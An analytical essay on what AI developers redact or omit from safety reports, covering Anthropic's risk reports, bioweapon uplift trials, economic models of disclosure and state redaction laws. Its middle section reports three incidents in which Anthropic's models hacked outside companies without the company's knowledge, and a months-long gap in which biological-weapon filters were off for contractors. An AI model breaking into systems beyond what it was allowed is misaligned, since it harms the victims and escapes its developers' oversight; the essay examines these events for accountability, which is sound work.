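In one trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while another also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People working without Claude scored 25%, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points. Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections was 2.8 times the score of the group without Claude.

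Readers can calculate from this that the threshold is 70% and that the range for Opus 4 runs from 50% to 76%, so the trial could not show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. Anthropic had already given that model the stronger protections. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, give or take 11 points. The top of its range is 53%, well below 70%, so the trial supports the decision to give it lighter protections. Nobody learns anything about weapons from these figures. The summary would be even better if it gave the number of participants and explained what the margins represent, and neither detail would be dangerous to publish.

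Readers should also distinguish withheld results from tests that nobody ran. In the summary, the Opus 4 scores appear in a column headed Claude Opus 4.6, with a note that Anthropic didn't repeat the trial on the newer model. Anthropic reserves this expensive test for weaker models whose need for stronger protections is in doubt. That is a sensible way to decide which protections to apply, but it means that even a full version of the report would contain no trial result for its most capable model.

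Anthropic reports scores on "Virology Task 1" and "Virology Task 2", which test whether a model can complete the process of acquiring a pathogen, from planning the work to laboratory protocols. The threshold for both is 0.8. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model with the lighter protections, scored 0.76 on Task 1 in the best of five attempts. That gap of 0.04 is hard to interpret without knowing what the task involves. The model may still be far from giving dangerous help if the missing points represent a step that defeats most people, or it may be almost there if they represent minor details.

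The labels reasonably hide the pathogen and the procedure, but they are not redactions as Anthropic uses the term and are not among the 16 marks. An outside virologist who had read the tasks could briefly explain how much the missing 0.04 matters.

Opus 4.6 passed the lower threshold on all six computational biology tasks and the upper threshold on three, which the summary doesn't identify. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet give substantial help with new kinds of biological weapon, but acknowledged that it had not worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most. The public can't see the tasks, but publishing them would solve only part of the problem, because even Anthropic was unsure how to turn the scores into a level of risk.

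Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a test about creatively engineering harmless organisms, while people with doctorates scored 0.14. Public safety is a weaker reason to withhold such questions, though Anthropic may still want to keep them out of future models' training data. Anthropic called the test a weak signal with no clear link to a threshold. Without an example question, readers can't judge whether Anthropic was right to discount a score about four times that of the experts.

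### Nuclear work with the US government

The February report has no results on nuclear weapons. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it chose to focus on chemical and biological weapons for now because knowledge speeds up their development more, while people who want a nuclear weapon are held back more by a lack of materials. Anthropic adds that it is working closely with the Department of Energy to make sure it models nuclear risks properly.

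The footnote explains why nuclear weapons don't have a chapter, but it doesn't give a reason for withholding any particular result. It doesn't disclose what the department tested, whether it reached a conclusion, or whether secrecy law, which covers much information about nuclear weapons, prevents Anthropic from reporting one. It therefore isn't evidence that the department has tested the models and found something alarming, as critics may suspect, or that a government partner would have objected if the risk were serious, as others may assume.

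Anthropic could narrow the possibilities without revealing anything about weapons by publishing the date of the last assessment, the models it covered and whether it led to any new safeguards. If the law forbids even that, the company could cite the legal ground, and readers would know that a result exists and that the company did not decide alone to withhold it.

### What the August report added

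The next full risk report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure that the biological weapons filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026. This changes how the February report reads, since it came out before the filters covered those conversations.

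In February, Anthropic had said that the life sciences company, users of Claude Gov and "a few hundred" other people could use its models without the filters. It did not mention contractors in that list. It also described regularly sending identical prompts to several platforms to confirm that the filters blocked the same things on each.

The February text doesn't show whether Anthropic hid the problem, didn't know about it, or didn't think of contractors as customers with an exemption. A public safety redaction directly follows the figure of a few hundred, so the full version may even have mentioned contractors. Anthropic could settle the question by stating when it discovered the gap. If that was after February, no rule about redactions would have helped, because Anthropic couldn't have disclosed a problem it hadn't noticed.

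Most press coverage focused instead on Anthropic raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". The Next Web considered the filters more serious. The commentator thezvi, who had been sceptical of the reports at first, was impressed that Anthropic had volunteered so much alarming information. Anthropic published at least one embarrassing failure in the report, which counts against the idea that it withholds everything that makes it look bad.

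### Break-ins by AI models

Reports on security incidents raise the same problem, but it is more complicated because the victims are other companies. In August 2026 the office of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, published a letter to Anthropic about three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked outside companies without its knowledge (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The letter acknowledged that Anthropic had disclosed some information, but complained that it had not released the logs and raised the possibility of negligence.

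A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar listed questions that lawmakers believed Anthropic had not fully answered. They asked which models, dates and kinds of test were included in the 141,006 test runs Anthropic had reviewed, and whether the company could now confirm that there were only three incidents. They also asked what instructions the models were given, what the models' written reasoning showed, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and how close one model had come to obtaining money.

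The number of runs means little without knowing what the review covered. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If only 3,000 of those runs, for example, gave a model any chance to reach an outside company, the rate among them would be one in 1,000. If the review left out some kinds of test, there might be further incidents that nobody has looked for.

Some of these requests would also be much more dangerous to answer than others. Full logs of a break-in could contain working attack methods and private details about the victims, so there is a good case for editing them or showing them only to investigators. The same may be true of parts of the models' reasoning. It is much harder to justify withholding the dates of the runs, the names of the models or the kinds of test on safety grounds, and none of these details would expose a victim. The lawmakers feared that Anthropic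 might have been negligent, and a missing log doesn't show that it was. Anthropic could answer the question about earlier warnings, which bears directly on negligence, without releasing any of the logs.

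## Can secrecy hide a weak safety assessment?

The lawmakers who wrote to Anthropic about the break-ins could not tell from the missing logs whether the company had been negligent. Silence alone is rarely enough to judge one company. But economists have worked out what to infer from silence on average, which depends on how many companies have an honest reason to keep quiet.

### Why silence should look bad

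In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately modelled firms that know how good they are and can prove it at no cost. In their models, outsiders assume the worst of a firm that keeps quiet, so all but the worst firms publish their proof.

Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explain the reasoning with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. Outsiders would guess that a silent student has 2.9, halfway between 2.0 and 3.8. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 would then gain by revealing their average. Once they do, the guess for the remaining students falls to 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down to the lowest average.

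If AI developers were in this position, they would publish safety reports without a law requiring it. A developer with a mediocre assessment would publish it so that readers didn't assume it was bad, and readers could safely assume that any unpublished assessment was among the worst.

### How honest excuses shelter dishonest ones

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why managers stay silent even when publishing would not hurt their firms' future earnings. In Dye's model, some managers have nothing to publish and cannot prove it. Investors can't distinguish them from managers who are hiding bad news, so they treat silence as a weaker sign of bad news. Smith notes that the model also covers managers who have information but can't credibly convey it. An AI developer is in much the same position if a contract or a secrecy law forbids it to publish.

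Suppose the quality of safety assessments is spread evenly from 0 (worthless) to 1 (excellent). A share q of developers is barred from publishing, whatever the quality of their work, so the average quality of their assessments is 1/2. The others publish only if doing so makes them look better than silence would. Readers know all this, but they can't tell which of the silent developers are barred.

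Readers therefore judge every silent developer by the average quality of the silent group, x. A free developer gains by publishing if its quality is above x and by staying silent if it is below, so x is also the cut-off for publishing.

The barred developers in the silent group are a share q of all developers, with an average quality of 1/2. The free developers who hide are a share (1 − q)x, and their average is x/2 because they are spread evenly between 0 and x. The average of the whole group must equal x:

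[q × 1/2 + (1 − q)x × x/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)x] = x

Multiplying both sides by 2[q + (1 − q)x] gives q + (1 − q)x² = 2qx + 2(1 − q)x². Collecting the terms that contain q on the left turns this into q(1 − x)² = x². Taking square roots gives √q(1 − x) = x, and therefore

x = √q / (1 + √q)

The formula also implies that the silent group makes up √q of all developers.

| Developers truly barred (q) | Free developers who hide | All developers who are silent | Silent developers with a true excuse |
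|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | The worst eleventh | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 4% | The worst sixth | 20% | 1 in 5 |
| 25% | The worst third | 50% | 1 in 2 |

Even when few developers are barred from disclosing details, many others can use the same excuse. If 4% are barred, another 16% stay silent by choice. Readers who accuse a silent developer of hiding something will then be wrong one time in five, and if 25% are barred, they will be wrong half the time. A barred developer with an excellent assessment also gets the same rating as the rest of the silent group, which is only 1/6 when 4% are barred, so honest developers have good reason to want someone to check the excuses.

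A trade secret makes publication costly instead of impossible, a case the economist Robert Verrecchia analysed in 1983. Suppose publishing costs every developer the same amount c, measured on the quality scale. A developer at the cut-off x gets x − c by publishing and x/2, the average quality of the silent developers, by staying silent. These are equal when x = 2c, so a cost of 0.05 would lead the worst tenth to stay silent. Smith thinks such costs explain silence better than Dye's model when a firm clearly has the information, and notes that companies often redact contracts they have to file with the US securities regulator. AI developers clearly have their own test results, so a developer that claims a trade secret should be able to explain what publication would cost it.

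### What checking the excuse would change

Suppose 25% of developers are barred and a trusted reviewer certifies the excuses of seven in eight of them. Barred developers then make up only 4% of those without a certificate. The cut-off for publishing falls from a third to a sixth, so half of the free developers who were hiding now publish. If the reviewer could certify every true excuse, unravelling would resume and all but the worst free developers would publish. Certified developers would also be better off, because readers would assume their assessments were of average quality. The certificate would not show that any particular assessment was good.

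Exposing false excuses works better when it comes with a penalty. Suppose that 4% of developers are barred from publishing their assessments, and that a reviewer uncovers seven in eight of the developers who are free to publish but hide, then publishes the quality of their assessments. Any developer that stays silent and is not exposed now looks more honest, and exposure leaves a developer no worse off than publishing would have. The worst third of free developers therefore try to hide, up from the worst sixth without the check. The check still helps, because the share of all developers who hide successfully falls from 16% to 4%.

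A penalty makes hiding bad news less attractive. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model firms that risk lawsuits if they fail to disclose bad news, and suggest that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information out of them. They also find that the risk of lawsuits leads firms to disclose less good news, so silence under such a law may become a fairly good sign.

### Where the economic models are unrealistic

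These models assume that whatever a firm publishes is true. Dye (1986) acknowledges in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that the results depend on managers being able to make announcements that others can verify. AI developers run and score many of their own tests, so a developer with a poor assessment can publish a confident account of it instead of keeping quiet.

In the models, readers also notice every omission and know what share of developers is truly barred from disclosing. In reality, nobody knows that share, and many readers overlook omissions that aren't marked. Developers can therefore hide more than the formula predicts. They also choose what to publish item by item, so a long report can omit the one result that matters.

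The excuse for withholding a passage may also be related to the quality of what it conceals. The public safety excuse is often strongest for alarming results, because describing the dangerous help a model gave can itself be dangerous. A developer with such a result may have both an honest and a self-serving reason to withhold the same passage, and may not know which one it acted on.

Finally, firms in the basic models care only about how they look today. Smith concedes that real managers disclose bad news more often than the models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits.

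### Are harmless details missing too?

Readers can test the public safety excuse by looking for details that would help nobody make a weapon. Four are particularly useful:

- **Sample size.** How many questions did the test have, and how often did the developer run it?
- **Baselines.** How did people, or earlier models, do on the same test?
- **Elicitation effort.** How hard did the testers try to draw out the model's abilities, for example with better prompts, extra tools or repeated attempts?
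- **The result that would have changed the decision.** What score would have led the developer to add safeguards or delay the release?

Public safety can explain why a report omits the name of a pathogen and a laboratory procedure, but not why it omits these details. If only one developer in 10,000 is truly barred from disclosing the number of questions in a test, the formula implies that only 1% of developers should withhold it. If many more do, they have probably been careless, rushed or unwilling to give the number, or they have noticed that readers don't mind.

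Developers should be careful about publishing the exact prompts they used for elicitation, which might help an attacker, but they can usually describe how much work they did. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example that lists a team of six researchers, eight weeks of work and a limit on the length of the model's answers. Without such information, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt to test it.

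STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, turns this kind of test into a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria, each of which a report can satisfy fully, partly or not at all. Information counts only if it appears in the report, so details available only in another paper do not. Developers lose no credit for leaving out a sensitive detail if an independent body vouches for it in the report.

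McCaslin and colleagues say that the STREAM standard applies only to the reporting, and that a report can comply even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as outsiders could discover the flaws by reading it. METR, for instance, found that Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

### What the 2025 reports left out

Reed and colleagues applied 23 of the criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

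| Harmless detail | What Reed and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Sample size | Developers could have filled some gaps by copying the number of questions from the paper that introduced the benchmark |
| Baselines | OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores for a virology test, but Google DeepMind didn't |
| Elicitation effort | No report gave full details |
| Result that would have changed the decision | No report stated this concretely |

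Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one of the three reports, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met at all. The differences between companies show that the missing details were safe to publish. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for the virology test but no expert scores, while the other two gave expert scores but no margins of error. Any of these companies would struggle to argue that a detail was dangerous when a rival had published it for a version of the same test.

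OpenAI's report was also uneven. It at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long questions on biological risk. The best figures for any single test were 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

The most serious omission is a statement of what results would have changed the decision. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI has "indicative thresholds" for internal use, and that Anthropic publishes a threshold for each test but not what combination of results would change its verdict. Publishing these details would not spread dangerous biological knowledge, and without them readers can't tell whether any result would have stopped the release.

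Developers can also safely disclose whether safeguards were switched on during testing, which can reverse the meaning of a score. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, and they found that most gave only one or the other. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't clearly define the term.

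Bowen and colleagues then ran their own tests to show why both results matter. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each scored 70–75% on questions about hazardous chemistry. When they rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A reader who had only the knowledge scores would think the two models equally risky. The compliance rates show a difference between them, but not how much o1 could reveal if someone got past its safeguards.

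Some companies published so little that the four-part test can hardly be applied. Meta reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" for malicious users of Llama 3.1, without giving the results behind the claim. In a 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, found that Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentioned expert-designed tests for chemical and biological risks but gave no numbers. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 did not mention safety tests, and the institute found no model card for xAI's Grok 3. The omissions matter more for Llama and R1 because anyone can download them.

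### The developers' reply

Developers can fairly object that details are often missing for reasons other than hiding a weak assessment. Their staff write these reports on tight commercial schedules, and several teams may contribute to one document. STREAM didn't exist when the three reports came out, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not have thought of some items, or may have withheld details of elicitation because those details were commercially valuable or could help attackers.

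A developer may also have good reasons not to name one decisive score. Safety teams often weigh many uncertain results together, and a fixed cut-off could force a decision that the rest of the evidence contradicts. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative list of results that would have raised the assessed risk. The developer could revise the list later, so readers would have something to check without the company being bound to a poor rule.

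Their study covers only three reports from one spring and only benchmarks in chemistry and biology, and they say that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. If critics fault these relatively open companies for every gap but ignore companies that publish nothing, developers have a reason to publish less.

These objections are good reasons not to treat a single gap as evidence of concealment, but they become weaker once someone has pointed out the gap. Reed and colleagues sent their findings to each company's safety team before publishing them, and a developer can add a sample size or a baseline to its next report in one sentence. A developer that forgot the detail has little reason to refuse to add it. If it still leaves the detail out and gives no reason, readers can more reasonably suspect that the detail is embarrassing.

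### A failure that Anthropic published

The gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters is a useful test of the theory, because Anthropic disclosed it even though it made the company look bad. For about eleven months, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody would have seen an alert.

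Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. In August it raised its February rating of the risk from very low to low.

Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it discovered the problem after its February report. If so, Anthropic left contractors out of that report because it didn't know about the problem, not because it was hiding it. The economic models don't cover this case because they assume that a firm knows what it has to disclose. Anthropic also admitted that the February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

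Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed on the platforms during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

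The search is reassuring, but it would have missed any harmful conversation that Claude Sonnet 5 failed to flag. A malicious contractor could also have hidden among the people paid to test the defences, since dangerous questions were part of their job. If 19 of those 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in five. Anthropic published enough numbers for outsiders to make this calculation, as the harmless-details test requires.

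The basic models do not predict this disclosure from a firm that cares only about its immediate image. The firm might have wanted a reputation for candour. It might also have feared a leak, although few of the contractors may have known that the filters were off.

The disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic publishes every failure. By August the company had closed the gap and found no clear misuse, so the news was less damaging than it might have been, and readers can't know what the company would have published if it had found an attacker. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other problems of this kind that it hadn't found. The disclosure also doesn't show that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals. The Next Web knew of no comparable disclosure from them, but they may have had no such gap, or may not have looked for one.

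The same report also contains a failure that the public can't assess. Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and had it review the chapter on misaligned AI. The model's review called the chapter largely faithful but objected to the full redaction of one incident. According to the review, the incident was among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models were aligned, and Anthropic could have described it more abstractly. A review by the company's own model is weak evidence of candour, but an objection from it is harder to dismiss. Anthropic published the objection and accepted it as fair, but left the incident redacted.

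## What may a developer redact under the law?

By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on what frontier developers must publish. All three laws let the developer decide first what to redact, and no state AI law expressly allows an official to restore a passage such as the incident that Anthropic left redacted.

### The same clause in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a frontier developer redact only what is "necessary" for one of the five purposes in the table below. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction permits. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

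The redaction clauses in New York and Illinois use almost the same words. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The redaction clause is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the act. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. However, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't require large developers to publish a safety framework until 2028.

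Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's Code of Practice, companies that sign the Code publish summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

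| Rule | Permitted grounds | Who judges them | Who may demand the full version | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The developer, unless the attorney general sues | Nobody named in the act | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same | The same | Nobody named, but a state office may make rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
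| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The auditor, but not officials | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU Code of Practice | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | The signatory, under the AI Office's supervision | The EU's AI Office | None in the Code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

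"Sensitive commercial information" is probably a broader category than trade secrets, because a fact can be commercially sensitive without meeting the legal test for a trade secret. The Code also doesn't ask signatories to mark or justify each removal. European readers may therefore learn less about the redactions than Californians do, although their regulator sees more of the text. Signing is voluntary, and ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, the law behind the Code. The European Commission has been able to enforce the relevant parts of the Act since August 2026.

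### How much the state clause demands

The word "necessary" should limit how much a developer removes. If blacking out one sentence protects a secret, blacking out the whole page isn't necessary. An attorney general could argue that a document with excessive redactions is not the "compliant document" that the law requires, and sue for a penalty. But the attorney general would first have to suspect that the redactions were excessive, usually without having seen the text. The five-year retention rule helps by preserving the evidence for a lawsuit or an investigation under the state's general powers.

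The duty to describe a redaction's "character" is also open to interpretation. A developer might write "trade secret" or "trade secret: how we generate test questions". The second description tells readers much more and gives a competitor very little. None of the three acts specifies how much detail is enough, and the exception for descriptions that would reveal too much gives developers more discretion. The footnotes in Anthropic's February risk report, which mostly named a broad category, would be a useful test of the wording, but the clause may not cover them. It applies only to documents published to comply with the act, which requires frameworks and summaries, not full risk reports.

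A developer can avoid the redaction clause by leaving a detail out from the start. In the invented virology test from earlier, the model beat specialists on ten hazardous questions. A developer that publishes the paragraph about this test with black bars must describe each redaction and keep the missing text for five years. It has neither duty if it publishes the two-sentence summary instead, because it has redacted nothing. SB 53 requires only summaries, so the less informative version may also be easier to defend.

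The main safeguard against this is that all three acts separately ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Writing that the model "scored below human experts" without mentioning the ten questions might well be misleading. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a developer could say it relied on the overall score.

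Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose more. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), one version required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire outside auditors from 2030. The enacted version does not require an audit, and a developer must describe how it "approaches" a list of subjects. New York's amended act is a little stricter and requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects.

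New York also dropped some of its original rules, in an amendment that narrowed the grounds for redaction but made redactions harder to check. JD Supra reports that before the amendment, developers had to send their safety protocol to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. They could redact it on wider grounds, including employee or customer privacy and the protection of confidential information generally. The New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, an early version of the bill, would have required developers to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as the model was in use plus five years, which for a model offered for four years would have meant nine years instead of five.

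All three acts penalise only large developers, those with yearly revenues above $500 million, and the penalties are small for companies of that size. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's yearly revenue. Ten improper redactions in one report may count as a single violation, because the violation is the failure to publish a compliant document. A developer that expected to lose more than $1 million by revealing a bad result could therefore save money by hiding it, even if it were certain to be fined, though the publicity might cost it more. Smaller frontier developers may also use the redaction clause, but the acts set no penalty if they misuse it.

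### Does federal law override the states?

No federal statute had displaced these laws by early December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states as still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

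President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so this one depends on the lawsuits and funding threats for its effect. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found in spring 2026 that the task force existed but that the Commerce Department's review of which state laws were onerous had stalled. A White House policy framework issued in March 2026 made recommendations to Congress but didn't override any state laws.

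The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the bill to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

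Under the revised version, a state could probably still adopt a stricter rule on what developers may black out, whereas the original might have prevented it. Keith quotes Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who objected even to a temporary freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that companies need one national standard and that conflicting rules burden small firms most.

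SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A secrecy clause in a contract for a government version of a model could therefore override California's publication duties for that model.

### How broad is a trade secret?

Trade secrecy is the broadest permitted ground for redaction, because almost any kind of information can qualify. Julius Hattingh, a legal scholar at Yale, sets out two general conditions in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025). The company must keep the information secret, and the information must be commercially valuable because competitors lack it. None of the three enacted laws adds its own definition of a trade secret.

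Model weights and training methods easily meet both conditions, but system prompts, research ideas, business strategies and knowledge of what doesn't work may meet them too. Hattingh points out that even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability could be a trade secret. A developer might then claim commercial protection for a headline test result even if publishing it would pose almost no security risk. Companies in other industries have made similarly broad claims, for example over the chemicals used in fracking, the ingredients of cigarettes and the algorithms used in criminal sentencing.

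Testing procedures can qualify as trade secrets because the law protects methods and processes as well as formulas and code. Suppose a developer invents a way to find dangerous abilities in a model at a tenth of the usual cost. A rival that learned the basic idea could copy the method and save just as much. Hattingh argues that the developer may lawfully redact the whole description if the idea alone is enough to reconstruct the procedure. Readers would then be unable to judge the test behind the published result.

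The commercial-value condition excludes some details from trade secret protection. A competitor would probably gain little from knowing that a test had 50 questions, that the developer ran it five times, or what most human baselines were. A developer that redacts these details as trade secrets has a weak claim, but under the enacted laws someone has to go to court to prove that it fails.

### Hattingh's argument and his two remedies

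Hattingh wrote in September 2025 about draft bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. His argument runs as follows:

1. The purpose of publishing a safety framework is to let outsiders examine it and hold the developer to it.
2. Some of the information they need for this, such as testing procedures, can be a genuine trade secret.
3. The bills let developers redact trade secrets however important the information is to safety, so a developer can obey the law and still publish a framework that nobody can evaluate.
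4. Developers also have an incentive to redact information that is only arguably a trade secret, since the question is often settled only in court.
5. The bills provide no procedure for testing such claims, so in practice every claim stands.
6. If the law protects AI trade secrets without limit now, companies may acquire a constitutional argument against stricter disclosure rules later.

He concludes that the law should limit trade secret redactions in the public interest and let the state contest them.

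The first three steps are hard to dispute, but they show only that harmful redactions are possible, not that they are common. His claim that nobody can test the redactions is slightly too strong for the enacted laws, because an attorney general can sue over a non-compliant document. However, a lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to check whether a single redaction was justified.

Hattingh's first remedy would forbid a trade secret redaction when disclosure is "necessary to reasonably inform the public about the nature and extent of catastrophic risks" or about how the developer manages them. Developers could still protect less important secrets and redact on other grounds, such as public safety. Hattingh would let legislators add specifics, such as always exempting model weights.

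Under Hattingh's second remedy, a developer would send its proposed redactions and its reasons to the attorney general, who would check them against the legal standard. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or propose another way to convey the information, and would then publish the corrected version. Legislators could make the review optional or mandatory, or give it to an independent body. Hattingh notes that federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' fracking rules already make companies justify secrecy claims, and that the chemical rules let members of the public petition for a challenge.

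None of the three states adopted either remedy. Illinois came closest to the second, because its auditors see unredacted documents and check compliance with the section that contains the redaction clause. But an auditor can only report a bad redaction, not reverse it, and even the attorney general receives a redacted audit report. Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to resolve disputed trade secret claims. New York moved further from his proposal, because the amended act doesn't include a power he had noted in the draft bill, which let officials request the unredacted protocol. The state's new AI office may require developers to send in their frameworks, which could restore some of that power. The EU Code gives its regulator the full documents but has no equivalent of his public-interest limit.

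Even if California had adopted both remedies, they might have changed less than Hattingh hoped. His public-interest limit applies only to trade secrets, and only five of the 16 marked gaps counted in Anthropic's February report were attributed to intellectual property. Developers could also respond by relabelling commercial redactions as safety ones. A review procedure would work better if it covered every ground for redaction and the reviewer were qualified to judge whether a passage is dangerous.

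### Why a promise of secrecy is hard to withdraw

Hattingh's constitutional argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. American courts treat trade secrets as property. A law that makes a company publish a secret may destroy the secret's value, so it can count as a taking even though the company still has the information.

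The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data about its pesticides to register them for sale. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed that such data would be kept confidential if the company designated it a trade secret. Congress then changed the law to let the agency disclose much of this data.

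The Court asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning that it had spent money in justified reliance on the information staying secret. The Court found that Monsanto had this expectation for data submitted between 1972 and 1978 under the law's promise of secrecy, so disclosing that data would be a taking. Monsanto had no such expectation for data submitted before 1972, when the law had promised nothing, or after 1978, because it knew the new rules when it chose to apply.

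The Court set aside a lower court's order blocking the law and left Monsanto to seek compensation. Hattingh writes that the Court struck down part of the law, which somewhat overstates the ruling. A taking is therefore sometimes allowed, but the government may have to pay for it, and an AI company's secrets could be very valuable.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston extended this protection when it invalidated a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report their ingredients to the state. The state could publish the ingredients where this "could reduce risks to public health", and it had never promised the companies secrecy. But according to Hattingh, the court found that the companies could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

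Suppose a developer spends heavily on a new testing method in 2027 and redacts it under SB 53, and in 2030 California decides that developers must publish such methods. The developer could argue that it invested when the statute expressly allowed it to protect trade secrets, and that courts should treat that permission as they treated the promise to Monsanto. California could reply that permission to redact a document is not a promise that the rules will never change. That reply is reasonable, but *Philip Morris* weakens it, because the companies in that case won without any promise. The state would have a much stronger position on methods developed after 2030.

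If SB 53 had included a public-interest limit from the beginning, a developer could hardly have expected complete secrecy, which is why Hattingh wants the limit early, even if nobody enforces it at first. New York is in a slightly better position than California because developers there have notice from the act that the state may add publication requirements. Hattingh also suggests that a state could make disclosure a condition of a benefit, such as protection from some lawsuits. He is less sure that access to the state's market would count, because the tobacco companies won their case even though they were selling in the state that wanted their ingredients disclosed.

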